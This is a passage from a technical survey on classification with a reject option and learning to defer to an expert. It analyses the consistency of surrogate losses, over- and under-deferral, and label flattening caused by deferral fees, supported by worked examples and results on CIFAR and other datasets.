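Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, tried to extend the method to more than two classes. Their predictor gives each class $y$ a score $g_y(x)$ and answers with the highest. They studied two surrogates that compare the score of the true class with each of the others. The additive loss puts $r(x)$ inside each comparison, and the multiplicative loss multiplies the comparisons by a function of $r(x)$. If the penalties are exponential, the two coincide:

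$$
L=\sum_{y'\neq y} e^{\alpha\left(r(x)+g_{y'}(x)-g_y(x)\right)}+c\,e^{-\beta r(x)}.
$$

The sum penalizes accepting an input on which other classes score too close to the true one, and the last term penalizes rejecting. This loss is sound for training the predictor, because the most probable class has the highest score at its minimum, but it fails for the rejector.

Let $\eta_y$ be the probability of class $y$ for some input. Once the class scores are at their best values, the classification penalty that remains at $r=0$ is

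$$
S=\Big(\sum_y\sqrt{\eta_y}\Big)^2-1,
$$

and the best rejector declines the input exactly when $S>c\beta/\alpha$. Chow's rule looks only at the highest probability. $S$ depends on all of them, and it is larger when the remaining probability is spread over many classes.

Consider two inputs in a problem with ten classes. For the first, one class has a probability of 98% and the other nine share the remaining 2% equally. For the second, two classes have a probability of 50% each. An answer has a 2% chance of being wrong on the first input and a 50% chance on the second, so at $c=0.1$ the system should answer the first and reject the second. But $S$ is exactly 1 for both, so the rejector must treat them alike whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

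Ni and colleagues derived a general condition that a surrogate has to meet to avoid this. Take an input whose top probability is exactly $1-c$, so that answering and rejecting are equally good. If $W$ is the expected surrogate loss on that input, with the class scores already at their best values, then $W$ must be flat at the rejector's boundary:

$$
\frac{\partial W}{\partial r}\bigg|_{r=0}=0\quad\text{for every }\eta\text{ with }\max_y\eta_y=1-c .
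$$

If $W$ slopes upwards there, training pushes $r$ below zero and the system rejects, whereas a downward slope makes it accept. With two classes the condition is easy to meet, because a top probability of 0.9 always leaves 0.1 for the only other class, so one choice of $\beta/\alpha$ makes the slope zero. With ten classes, the remaining 0.1 may all belong to one other class or be split among all nine, and the slope has to be zero in every case. The usual losses violate the condition because they penalise the predictor for each other class separately, so the best attainable penalty changes with the number of plausible classes. Ni and colleagues showed that logistic penalties fail in the same way as exponential ones.

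### False rejects against false accepts

Ni and colleagues call an input a false reject if the rejector rejects it when it should have accepted it, and a false accept if the rejector accepts it when it should have rejected it. The exponential loss cannot avoid both, and the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ determines which kind occurs. A larger $\beta$ increases the penalty for rejection in training, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the classification penalty grow faster as the rejector accepts more strongly.

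With $K$ classes, the system makes no false rejects if

$$
\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\;\ge\;(K-2)+2\sqrt{(K-1)\frac{1-c}{c}},
$$

and no false accepts if

$$
\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{c}} .
$$

For two classes, the two bounds are equal, so one value satisfies both. For ten classes and $c=0.1$, the ratio would have to be at least 26 and at most 6.

At a ratio of 6, the system rejects inputs with as little as a 1% chance of error if that 1% is spread evenly over the other nine classes, even though rejection is worthwhile only above a 10% chance of error. At 26, it never rejects needlessly, but it still answers when three classes are equally likely and its answer has a two-in-three chance of being wrong. At 16, the midpoint, it makes both kinds of mistake. It rejects some inputs with a 5% chance of error and still answers when two classes are equally likely, which means a 50% chance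 of error.

In this design, raising $\beta$ to reduce over-deferral therefore removes false rejects on inputs with many unlikely rivals but adds false accepts on inputs with one or two strong ones.

To test whether trained networks behave this way, Ni and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data from eight overlapping classes, using the multiplicative loss with logistic penalties at each of the two extreme ratios. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy and rejected an input when its top probability was at most $1-c$. This threshold method came closest to the best possible loss at every rejection cost, so its rejection rates are a reasonable guide to the correct rates. At $c=0.05$ it rejected 34% of inputs. With the multiplicative loss, the ratio meant to avoid false accepts led to 46% being rejected, and the ratio meant to avoid false rejects led to 25%,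 as the theory predicts.

At $c=0.2$ the pattern is less clear. The threshold rejected 28%, the first setting 23%, and the second nothing. Ni and colleagues read these results as agreeing with their analysis, but the fit is poor, because the system should reject too much and instead rejected less than the threshold, the best method. Training difficulties probably account for part of the result, since the networks had only three hidden units and their rejection rates varied a good deal between runs.

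### Separate rejectors against confidence thresholds

Ni and colleagues also compared the methods on five public datasets, using small neural networks and ten runs each. They used validation data to choose $\beta$ from the two extreme values and their mean. The table compares the additive loss, using logistic penalties, with the cross-entropy threshold at $c=0.2$.

| Dataset (classes) | Loss, separate rejector | Loss, threshold | Rejected, separate rejector | Rejected, threshold |
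|---|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle (4) | 0.120 | 0.110 | 56% | 48% |
| satimage (6) | 0.087 | 0.078 | 25% | 22% |
| covtype (7) | 0.211 | 0.208 | 82% | 73% |
| yeast (10) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 100% | 98% |
| letter (26) | 0.103 | 0.083 | 46% | 37% |

The separate rejector rejected more inputs than the threshold on all five datasets and never had the lower loss. On the letter data, which has the most classes, it rejected about 10 percentage points more inputs and still let through slightly more errors (1.1% of all inputs compared with 1.0%), so it would have done worse there whatever the penalty for rejecting an input.

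The yeast data are so hard that rejecting nearly every input is sensible at $c=0.2$, but not at $c=0.4$. At $c=0.4$, the threshold system answered 15% of inputs and had a loss of 0.374, while the rejector trained with the additive loss still rejected nearly every input and had a loss of 0.400.

The multiplicative loss more often rejected too few inputs. On the vehicle data at $c=0.2$ it rejected 37% of inputs, compared with the threshold's 48%, and had a higher loss, 0.125. On satimage it rejected 16% and again had a higher loss than the threshold. These results fit the theory's prediction that a separate rejector can reject too many inputs or too few, but they don't isolate the cause. The multiplicative loss is not convex, both losses require fitting a second function, and Ni and colleagues suggest that the rejector may fail to learn when the data are hard.

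Cross-entropy does not contain the rejection cost $c$, so a hospital that revises $c$ only has to move the threshold, whereas a jointly trained classifier and rejector need retraining. Ni and colleagues proved that the system loss exceeds its optimum by at most $\sqrt{2t}$, where $t$ is the amount by which the cross-entropy exceeds its minimum, so the method is Bayes-consistent.

Some threshold methods also perform badly. Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal had already proved guarantees for thresholds on hinge losses in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015). But when Ni and colleagues tested one of these methods on the letter data at $c=0.2$, it rejected 51% of inputs and had a loss of 0.146, which was worse than the result with the additive loss. They found that its results depended heavily on where they set the threshold. Cross-entropy thresholds can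 fail too. On covtype at $c=0.05$, the loss was 0.056, higher than the 0.05 from rejecting every input.

These findings are compatible with those of Cortes and colleagues, and with Mao's view that confidence thresholds are suboptimal in general unless the predictor is the ideal one. A threshold works well when the predictor's probabilities are nearly right, which is easier to achieve with a flexible network than with a linear predictor. A separate rejector helps when the predictor is too limited for its outputs to show where it is likely to be wrong, provided that the surrogate places the rejector's boundary correctly. The two sets of experiments also used different baselines, since Cortes and colleagues did not test a threshold on probabilities trained with cross-entropy.

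### Losses that meet the condition

Ni and colleagues had shown that the usual losses fail, but they left open whether any surrogate for a separate rejector could be Bayes-consistent with many classes. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, proved that some are. They considered surrogates of the form

$$
L=\ell(h,x,y)\,e^{\alpha r(x)}+\Psi(c)\,e^{-\beta r(x)},
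$$

where $\ell$ is an ordinary classification loss and $\Psi$ is an increasing function of the rejection cost. Such a surrogate can have a guarantee only if the lowest expected value of $\ell$ on each input equals

$$
\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\Psi\big(1-\max_y\eta_y\big).
$$

The lowest expected classification penalty must depend only on the highest class probability. Cross-entropy does not meet this requirement, because its lowest expected value is the entropy of the class probabilities, which also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

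Mean absolute error does qualify. It is 1 minus the probability that the predictor assigns to the true class. The best prediction puts all the probability on the likeliest class, so the lowest expected penalty is $e=1-\max_y\eta_y$, the chance that the best answer is wrong. With $\alpha=\beta$ and $\Psi(c)=c$, the rejector then minimises $e\cdot e^{\alpha r}+c\,e^{-\alpha r}$, and the minimum is at

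$$
r=\frac{1}{2\alpha}\ln\frac{c}{e}.
$$

This is positive exactly when $e<c$, which is Chow's rule. At $c=0.1$, $r$ is now positive for the input with a 98% class and negative for the coin toss.

Mao and colleagues also proved guarantees for two other losses. The margin loss falls from 1 to 0 as the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class grows from zero to a set width. The constrained hinge loss penalises high scores for wrong classes and requires all scores to sum to zero. The proofs assume that every class's score comes from the same family of functions and that class scores and rejector values can each be any real number. Linear models and ordinary neural networks satisfy this. The guarantees also apply to restricted families, but with an extra term for what the family cannot represent, which matters more when the model is small.

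The guarantee for mean absolute error is weak in practice. With $n$ classes and unrestricted functions, a small surrogate excess of $t$ guarantees only that the excess system loss is at most $2n\sqrt{t}$. For ten classes and $t=0.0001$, this limit is 0.2. At $c=0.1$, a system that rejects every input is never more than 0.1 above the optimum, so even a nearly perfect surrogate value does not rule it out. The margin loss has a much tighter limit, 0.02 for the same $t$, but it is hard to minimise because it is not convex.

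Mao and colleagues also give an example that a separate rejector can handle but an extra rejection class cannot. The inputs lie in a disc divided by a line. On one side, the two classes are equally likely at every point, so the system should reject. On the other side, a second line separates the classes perfectly. Two linear functions, one for the predictor and one for the rejector, solve this problem. If rejection is instead a third class with its own linear score, the system rejects where that score is higher than both of the others. This region is a wedge, so it cannot match the side that the system should reject.

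Their experiments used three sets of small images. On CIFAR-10, photographs in ten classes, with $c=0.05$, the jointly trained pair with mean absolute error rejected 17% of images and had a system loss of 3.64%. Mozannar and Sontag's extra-class method rejected 26%, had a loss of 4.48%, and was less accurate overall. But 17% was probably too low, because when Mao and colleagues trained the predictor first with cross-entropy and fitted the rejector afterwards, the system rejected 23% and had a loss of 3.31%. By their figures, each extra rejection prevented at least 0.11 errors, about twice $c$.

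On CIFAR-100 with $c=0.15$, the jointly trained pair had a loss of 14.99%, with a standard deviation of 0.01 points over three runs. Rejecting every image gives a loss of exactly 15%, so the pair almost certainly rejected nearly all of them, though Mao and colleagues do not report the rejection rate. The extra-class method had a loss of 10.40%, and fitting the rejector afterwards gave 9.23%, so answering more of the images could have lowered the loss considerably.

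The likely reason is that a network trained with mean absolute error learns very slowly when there are many classes. If the network gives the true class a probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's score is $p(1-p)$, compared with $1-p$ for cross-entropy. At the start of training on a hundred classes, $p$ is about 0.01, so the slope is about a hundred times smaller than with cross-entropy. Another method in the same comparison, which used a loss partway between cross-entropy and mean absolute error, also ended at 14.99%. A predictor that has learned almost nothing is wrong on almost every image, so the system will reject nearly all of them even if the surrogate places the rejection boundary perfectly.

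## Rejection as an extra class, and how a deferral fee weakens the classifier

Cross-entropy trains networks well, but with three or more classes it puts a separate rejector's boundary in the wrong place. Mozannar and Sontag kept cross-entropy but replaced the separate rejector with an extra class. Their loss is Bayes-consistent for any number of classes.

Systems trained this way can still reject far more inputs than they should. Even with a fixed rejection cost, the reject class scores almost as high as the correct class on easy inputs. With a fee for consulting an expert, the loss also rewards wrong labels, so the classifier fits its training data poorly.

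### From K classes to K+1

Suppose there are $K$ classes, and output $K+1$ stands for rejecting or deferring. On each training example, output $i$ has a cost $\kappa_i$. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss is

$$
L=-\sum_{i=1}^{K+1}\Big(\max_j \kappa_j-\kappa_i\Big)\log s_i ,
$$

where $s_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to output $i$. Each output has a weight equal to the amount by which it beats the most expensive output. In ordinary classification every wrong class costs 1, so the true class has weight 1, the others have weight 0, and the formula is cross-entropy.

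With a fixed rejection cost $c$, the most expensive output is a wrong class, which costs 1, so the loss becomes

$$
L=-\log s_y-(1-c)\log s_{K+1}.
$$

Every example now has two labels, its true class with weight 1 and "reject" with weight $1-c$. The weights add up to $2-c$. If class $y$ has probability $\eta_y$ on some input, the lowest expected loss comes from giving that class the probability $\eta_y/(2-c)$ and giving rejection the probability

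$$
\frac{1-c}{2-c}.
$$

Rejection has the highest probability exactly when $1-c$ exceeds the largest $\eta_y$, which is Chow's rule.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Consistent Multi-Class Classification with Rejection to be Compatible with Arbitrary Losses*, proved that learning with rejection is equivalent to ordinary classification with "reject" as an extra class. If a share $(1-c)/(2-c)$ of the examples at every input are relabeled "reject" and the rest keep their true class, the amount by which any system's system loss exceeds the optimum is $2-c$ times the amount by which its error rate on the relabeled dataset exceeds the optimum. Designers can therefore replace cross-entropy with any loss that is consistent for ordinary classification.

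### A near-tie on every easy input

The reject label has the same share on every input, however easy the input is. At $c=0.1$ that share is 0.9/1.9, or 47%. If the class of an input is certain, that class has the other 53%, so the correct decision leads by only five percentage points. If two classes are equally likely, each has 26%, and rejection leads by 21 points.

These leads are proportional to the unnecessary loss that the wrong decision would add, which is 0.1 for rejecting the certain input and 0.4 for answering the coin toss. The mistakes that a slightly inaccurate network makes most readily therefore add little loss each, but easy inputs usually far outnumber coin tosses. Needlessly rejecting a fifth of all inputs, at 0.1 each, adds 0.02 to the system loss, which can be more than the loss from all the errors of a good classifier.

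The near-tie is also hard for a network to maintain. The supplementary material for “Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert” gives a formula for the best deferral score when the class scores $g_1,\dots,g_K$ are fixed. With a fixed rejection cost it becomes

$$
g_{K+1}=\ln\sum_{y=1}^{K}e^{g_y}+\ln(1-c).
$$

At $c=0.1$ the last term is −0.105, so as training raises the score of the right class to 5 or 10, the reject score has to rise with it and stay about 0.1 below. A final layer that computes each score as a weighted sum of the same features cannot match this formula exactly, because the logarithm of the sum is not itself a weighted sum of those features.

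Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested the extra-class loss against several other methods and found that it rejected more often, sometimes with worse results. Cao and colleagues measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10, three image datasets with ten classes each. The table gives the system loss and the share of images rejected. The threshold method is again cross-entropy with Chow's rule. Generalised cross-entropy is a loss partway between cross-entropy and mean absolute error.

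| Dataset and rejection cost | Threshold | Extra class, cross-entropy | Extra class, generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.05 | 0.023, 25% | 0.038, 50% | 0.032, 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.10 | 0.036, 18% | 0.067, 53% | 0.051, 39% |
| SVHN, 0.05 | 0.033, 14% | 0.042, 33% | 0.027, 20% |
| SVHN, 0.20 | 0.062, 8% | 0.060, 12% | 0.054, 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 0.044, 30% | 0.046, 45% | 0.038, 35% |
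| CIFAR-10, 0.20 | 0.105, 15% | 0.097, 17% | 0.091, 18% |

On Fashion-MNIST at $c=0.05$, the extra class with cross-entropy rejected twice as many images as the threshold and still let through more errors (1.3% of all images, against 1.0%), so it would have been worse at any rejection cost. At $c=0.1$, it rejected 34 percentage points more of the images than the threshold did, but this prevented errors on only 0.3% of images. Each extra rejection prevented fewer than 0.01 errors on average and incurred a rejection cost of 0.1.

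On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the excess depends on the rejection cost. At 0.05, the extra class with cross-entropy rejected far more than the threshold did and had a higher loss. At 0.20, it rejected slightly more and had a lower loss, and on CIFAR-10 it prevented about one error for every two extra rejections. Cao and colleagues attribute the threshold's poor results to overconfidence, which makes it reject too little. The near-tie would produce this dependence on cost, because the lead over rejection of a class that is certain is $c/(2-c)$, which grows from 0.026 to 0.11 between these two costs.

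Generalised cross-entropy widens the lead. Cao and colleagues proved that its best output is each share raised to a power, 3.3 at the setting they used, and rescaled so that the results sum to 1. When one class is certain, it then leads rejection by 59% to 41% at $c=0.1$, instead of 53% to 47%. Generalised cross-entropy had a lower system loss than cross-entropy with the same extra class in all 18 combinations of dataset and cost that they tried. But the near-tie cannot fully explain the excess rejection, because generalised cross-entropy still rejected half the images on Fashion-MNIST at $c=0.05$. A third loss, built from sigmoid functions of the differences between scores, rejected 31% there and had a system loss of 0.022, slightly below the threshold's.

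### An expert without a fee

When the alternative to answering is an expert who charges nothing, deferral costs 0 if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The general formula then gives

$$
L=-\log s_y-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log s_{K+1},
$$

where $m$ is the expert's answer. The deferral label is present only on examples that the expert gets right. If the expert's accuracy on an input is $q$, the best output gives class $y$ the probability $\eta_y/(1+q)$ and deferral the probability $q/(1+q)$, so the system defers when the expert is more accurate than the predictor.

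Mozannar and Sontag tested this loss on CIFAR-10 images with an expert that imitated an average human annotator and was right 95.2% of the time. Their system was 96.3% accurate and classified 52% of the images itself. A method that estimated the confidence of the classifier and the expert separately was 95.1% accurate and classified 79% itself. The extra 28 points of deferral prevented 1.2 points of error, or 0.043 errors per deferral. These deferrals are worthwhile if the expert is free, but they would have increased the system loss if each consultation had cost 0.05.

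They also proposed an adjustable weight $\alpha$ for the true class on examples that the expert gets right. A value below 1 lets a small network neglect those examples and concentrate on the ones the expert gets wrong, but it also moves the deferral boundary. On an input whose class is certain, that class has a weight of $1-(1-\alpha)q$ and deferral has a weight of $q$, the expert's accuracy. At $\alpha=0.5$, the loss therefore favours deferral whenever $q$ exceeds two thirds, even though the predictor would never be wrong. This could do little harm in their main CIFAR-10 experiments, because the expert was perfect on some classes and guessed at random on the rest. With an expert who is right 70% of the time, each such deferral would raise the expected error from 0 to 0.3.

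### What a fee adds to the loss

Mozannar and Sontag remarked that their analysis easily accommodates an additional fee for consulting the expert. Their consistency proof does, but the fee changes what the network has to learn. The table gives the weight of each output on a single example.

| Situation | True class | Each wrong class | Reject or defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection at cost $c$ | 1 | 0 | $1-c$ |
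| Expert right, no fee | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert wrong, no fee | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert right, fee $c_0$ | 1 | 0 | $1-c_0$ |
| Expert wrong, fee $c_0$ | $1+c_0$ | $c_0$ | 0 |

In the last row, deferring has a cost of $1+c_0$, the expert's mistake plus the fee. This is the most expensive output, and each class is weighted by how much lower its cost is. A wrong prediction has a cost of 1, so every wrong class gets a weight of $c_0$. With 100 classes and a fee of 0.1, the true class has a weight of 1.1 and the 99 wrong classes have a combined weight of 9.9, so 90% of the training weight on such an example trains the network toward wrong answers.

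Narasimhan and colleagues identified this as label smoothing, a technique that moves part of the weight from the true label to all the others. A small amount of smoothing can make a classifier less overconfident. Here the amount depends on the fee and the number of classes, and is not chosen for its effect on the classifier. They found the same kind of term in the one-versus-all (OvA) loss, an alternative to cross-entropy that scores each class separately, after extending it to handle a fee.

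The term does have a purpose, because deleting it would cause over-deferral even with unlimited data. The best label would then have a weight of $p$, its probability, and deferral would have a weight of $(1-c_0)q$, so the system would defer when $p<(1-c_0)q$ instead of when $p<q-c_0$. With an expert who is right half the time, the boundary would move from 0.40 to 0.45 at a fee of 0.1, and from 0.10 to 0.30 at a fee of 0.4.

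*Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) assumes that deferral never costs more than 1, the cost of a wrong prediction, and suggests normalising the cost to achieve this. The smoothing term then disappears, but the effect on the boundary depends on which costs are normalised. With a fee of 0.1, the highest deferral cost is 1.1. If the designer divides only the deferral cost by 1.1, the cost of deferring to the same expert falls from 0.60 to 0.545, and the boundary again moves to about 0.45. Dividing the cost of a wrong prediction by 1.1 as well keeps the boundary at 0.40, but deferring to a mistaken expert then costs more than a wrong prediction again, so the smoothing term returns.

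### How the fee flattens the labels

Averaging the weights over the possible classes and the expert's possible answers gives the output that the network should learn for each input:

$$
\text{class } y:\ \frac{\eta_y+c_0(1-q)}{Z},\qquad
\text{deferral}:\ \frac{(1-c_0)\,q}{Z},
$$

$$
Z=1+(1-c_0)\,q+K c_0(1-q).
$$

The best label scores higher than deferral when $\eta_y+c_0-c_0q>q-c_0q$. The $c_0q$ terms cancel, leaving the correct rule, $\eta_y+c_0>q$. But every probability is divided by $Z$, which grows with the number of classes.

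Suppose there are 100 classes, the deferral fee is 0.1, and the expert is right half the time. On some input, the most likely class has a probability of 0.6, the next has 0.2, and the other 98 share the remaining 0.2. The expected cost is 0.4 for answering and 0.6 for deferring, so the system should answer. $Z$ is 6.45, but it would be 1.5 without the fee.

| Output | Target without a fee | Target with a fee of 0.1 |
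|---|---|---|
| Likeliest class | 0.400 | 0.101 |
| Second class | 0.133 | 0.039 |
| The other 98 classes together | 0.133 | 0.791 |
| Deferral | 0.333 | 0.070 |

The true probabilities of the two leading classes differ by 0.40, but with the fee their targets differ by only 0.062. Answering has an expected loss 0.20 lower than deferring, but the corresponding targets differ by only 0.031. The fee therefore makes the correct decision harder to learn, even though it makes deferral less attractive.

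If the network underestimates the most likely class by 0.02 and overestimates deferral by as much, it will defer this input and waste 0.20. An error of just over 0.03 in each of the two most likely classes would make it predict the wrong one. Errors can also make the system predict on inputs that it should defer, so flattening can cause both needless and missed deferrals. This argument assumes that flattening doesn't change the size of the network's errors. If they shrank in proportion to the gaps, no decision would change, so only experiments can show how much harm flattening does.

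The expert's accuracy matters as much as the fee. $Z$ falls to about 2.4 with an expert who is right 94% of the time and rises to 10.9 with one who guesses among 100 classes. The flattening is therefore worst on inputs where the expert is useless and the system depends entirely on its own classifier.

These problems can occur even when the loss is consistent. Adding the same amount to every class doesn't change their order, so the exact minimum of the loss still gives the right decision, but a network only gets near that minimum. For the input above, the lowest possible expected loss is 28.1 if the 98 unlikely classes are equally likely. Raising deferral until it ties with the best class adds only 0.018 to the loss, less than 0.1%. Nearly all of the 28.1 comes from the weight on unlikely classes, so a network can lower its loss more by slightly improving its fit to that weight than by getting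 the deferral decision right.

### Underfitting on CIFAR-100

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the effect on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with an eight-layer network as the classifier and a 32-layer network as the expert. They trained the classifier with the extra-class loss at fees between 0 and 1. As the fee rose, the classifier's accuracy fell substantially even on its training images, which means it was underfitting. Its predicted probabilities also became more evenly spread over the classes, as expected from the flattened targets.

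A control experiment in the supplement replaced the expert's error plus a fee with a constant rejection cost. Training accuracy did not fall as this cost varied over the same range, so the extra output alone did not cause the underfitting. A constant cost of at most 1 gives wrong classes no weight. With the fee, accuracy fell less on CIFAR-10, where the smoothing covers ten classes instead of 100. The OvA loss also underfitted on CIFAR-100.

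The effect is probably smaller with Mozannar and Sontag's original loss than in the experiment. Narasimhan and colleagues used a simplified version that takes $1+c_0$ as the highest cost on every example, so it smooths the labels even when the expert is right, whereas the original does so only when the expert is wrong. In the worked example, the simplified version would reduce the gap between the best label and deferral to 0.017 instead of 0.031.

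The supplement also tests a small network that can defer images to a larger one trained on all the classes. On CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet, systems trained with either the extra-class loss or OvA kept deferring a large share of images even at high fees. This over-deferral raised their overall accuracy but also their system loss. When the expert knew only some of the classes, systems trained with either loss at high fees were much less accurate than the same small network trained with ordinary cross-entropy and never deferring.

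### Smoothing towards a single label

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, noticed that the smoothing term does more than the decision requires. To decide whether to defer, the system has to compare deferral only with the best label, so only that label needs the additional $c_0(1-q)$.

During training nobody knows which label is best, so they use the class with the highest score at that moment. When the expert is wrong, the fee's weight goes to that class alone. With cross-entropy, the loss is

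$$
L=-\log s_y-c_0\,\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\max_{y'\le K}\log s_{y'}-(1-c_0)\,\mathbf{1}[m=y]\log s_{K+1}.
$$

When the expert gets an example wrong, the weights now add up to $1+c_0$ regardless of the number of classes. In the worked example, once the network ranks the classes correctly, the targets are 0.433 for the most likely class, 0.133 for the second class and 0.300 for deferral. The gap between the two classes rises from 0.062 to 0.30, and the gap between the most likely class and deferral rises from 0.031 to 0.133.

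Liu and colleagues proved that the loss is Bayes-consistent with cross-entropy, OvA and asymmetric softmax (ASM), another replacement for cross-entropy, even though the method seems circular because the network reinforces its own current guess. They fix the class that receives the additional weight and show that the lowest attainable loss is smallest when that class is the most probable one. At the overall minimum, the highest-scoring class is therefore the most probable one, and comparing its score with the deferral score gives the right decision about whether to defer.

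With cross-entropy, a wrong guess can persist only if the additional weight lifts its class above the best one, which requires their probabilities to differ by less than $c_0(1-q)$. In the example, this limit is 0.05, far below the actual difference of 0.40. With a fee of 0.4 and an expert who guesses, the limit is almost 0.4, so early mistakes could matter more. The consistency proof does not rule this out, because it concerns the overall minimum and training may stop elsewhere.

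Liu and colleagues also proved that the excess system loss is at most a constant times the square root of the excess surrogate loss. For inputs on which the expert's accuracy is below some level, they give a stronger bound on the classifier's own error, proportional to the excess surrogate loss. The constant in this bound shrinks as the expert gets worse. With the original loss, by contrast, flattening is most severe on these inputs.

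### Deferral and errors before and after the correction

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-100 with a simulated expert. The expert was right with 94% probability on the first 50 classes and guessed on the other 50. The table shows some of their results per 100 test images, with the original loss first and the corrected one second. The errors, which include the expert's, are the published system loss minus the deferral fees.

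| Loss and fee | System loss | Images deferred | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASM, 0.10 | 22.11, 21.71 | 22.0, 7.3 | 19.9, 21.0 |
| ASM, 0.40 | 35.11, 23.42 | 13.0, 2.2 | 29.9, 22.5 |
| OvA, 0.10 | 24.69, 22.86 | 23.8, 11.1 | 22.3, 21.8 |
| OvA, 0.30 | 42.66, 23.99 | 34.4, 6.8 | 32.3, 21.9 |
| Cross-entropy, 0.10 | 22.18, 20.56 | 19.8, 19.0 | 20.2, 18.7 |
| Cross-entropy, 0.40 | 35.32, 24.41 | 12.9, 11.9 | 30.2, 19.6 |

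With ASM at a fee of 0.10, the system answered 78.0% of images itself under the original loss and 92.7% after the correction. The additional 14.6 deferrals per 100 images under the original loss prevented about 1.1 errors but added about 1.5 in fees, so they would have been worthwhile only at a fee below 0.073. The system losses differ by 0.40, less than twice the standard error of the difference, so the net harm is uncertain, although the drop in deferral after the correction is far too large to be chance.

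OvA at a fee of 0.30 is much worse. The system deferred 34.4 images per 100 instead of 6.8 and also made ten more errors, so it would have been worse even if the expert were free. Here the harm from the weak classifier adds to the harm from the poor deferral decisions.

With cross-entropy, the correction hardly changed the deferral rate in this setting. At a fee of 0.40, it cut errors per 100 images from 30.2 to 19.6, but deferrals by only one. Liu and colleagues also measured the classifier's error on all images, as if it never deferred. This error rose with the fee under the original losses but stayed almost level under the corrected ones.

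With a weaker expert, the corrected loss instead increased deferral. When the expert had a 75% chance of being right on the first 50 classes and the fee was 0.10, the system answered 89.8% of images if trained with the original cross-entropy loss and 84.5% if trained with the corrected loss. This difference is weak evidence because the first figure varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The results are steadier at higher fees. At 0.40, the original loss led to 5.9 deferrals per 100 images and the corrected loss to 10.7, but the system losses were 33.27 and 25.62. The original system saved about two points in fees but made almost ten more errors per 100 images.

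Underfitting does not always appear as over-deferral. Across two experts on CIFAR-100 and two versions of CIFAR-10, each at four fees, the correction reduced deferral in all 16 settings with ASM and in 15 with OvA. With cross-entropy, it reduced deferral in only five settings and increased it in 11. The system loss fell in 47 of the 48 comparisons, though some of the differences are negligible. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), correcting cross-entropy made no difference at fees of 0.10 and 0.20. The smaller benefit with ten classes agrees with the formula for $Z$.

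Achieving a lower system loss than the original method is also a modest improvement at high fees. Mozannar and Sontag trained a 28-layer network of the same type on CIFAR-100, and without deferral it misclassified 20.7% of test images. Liu and colleagues held out a tenth of the training images, so their network would probably have done slightly worse. Even so, at a fee of 0.30, the original loss functions gave system losses of 31 to 43, clearly worse than never deferring. The corrected loss functions gave 23 to 24, which may have been no better than never deferring.

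In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) consider the problem successfully mitigated for a single expert, both by this correction and by post-hoc methods that leave the fee out of the classifier's training. They also find that several experts can flatten the labels without any fee. The 2024 results support their judgement about a single expert better for the classifier's accuracy than for its deferral decisions. With the 94% expert and a fee of 0.40, the corrected cross-entropy loss still led to 11.9 deferrals per 100 images, compared with 2.2 for corrected ASM. The 9.7 extra deferrals prevented 2.9 errors, or 0.30 per deferral, which is less than the 0.40 fee for each.

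## Misjudged confidence in the model or in the expert

Chow's rule gives the right decision only if the model's estimated top probability falls on the correct side of $1-c$. A network can predict the right class but assign it too low a probability, and the system then rejects inputs it should keep. Deferral also requires estimating the probability that the expert is right, and overestimating it also makes the system defer inputs it should keep.

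### Too little confidence and too much

Label smoothing makes a network underconfident, whether the designer chose it or a deferral fee introduced it. With smoothing of 0.1 and ten classes, each training label loses a tenth of its weight, and all ten classes share that tenth equally. If a class has a true probability of $p$, a network that fits these labels perfectly reports

$$
0.9\,p+0.01 .
$$

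At $c=0.1$, the system should keep an input whose top probability is 0.95, because answering has an expected loss of only 0.05. But the network outputs 0.865, which is below 0.9, so the system rejects the input for a loss of 0.1. The output reaches 0.9 only when the true probability is about 0.989, so the system behaves as if $c$ were 0.011. If $c$ is below 0.09, the system rejects everything, since the output never exceeds 0.91. Smoothing doesn't change the ranking of the inputs, so a threshold of 0.82 would restore the right decisions if the amount of smoothing were known.

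Overconfidence makes the system reject too few samples. If the network reports 0.95 when the true probability is 0.8, the system answers at an expected loss of 0.2 when it could have rejected at a loss of 0.1. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found an extreme case on Fashion-MNIST at $c=0.1$. They had tried to correct the overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant chosen on held-out data, but a cross-entropy threshold still rejected only about one image in 10,000, and 7.8% of its answers were wrong. The extra-class method rejected 29% of the images and had about half the loss, 0.038 against 0.078. But the cross-entropy threshold that Cao, Cai and colleagues tested in 2022 rejected 18% of Fashion-MNIST images at the same $c$.

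When the system can defer to an expert, its decision depends on the difference between its confidence in the model and its confidence in the expert. If it underrates the model by 0.05 and overrates the expert by 0.05, it exaggerates the benefit of deferring by 0.10. If it overrates both by 0.05, the errors cancel.

### An expert who seems more than 100% accurate

Without a fee, the extra-class loss has its minimum where the deferral output $u$ equals $q/(1+q)$, with $q$ the expert's accuracy on the input. Solving for $q$ gives the estimate

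$$
\hat q=\frac{u}{1-u}.
$$

A perfect expert corresponds to $u=1/2$, so $u$ should never be higher. But a softmax output can take any value between 0 and 1, and at $u=0.6$ the estimated accuracy is 150%. The formula also magnifies small errors. If an expert is 90% accurate, $u$ should be 0.474, and if the network overshoots by 0.02, the estimated accuracy rises to 97.5%.

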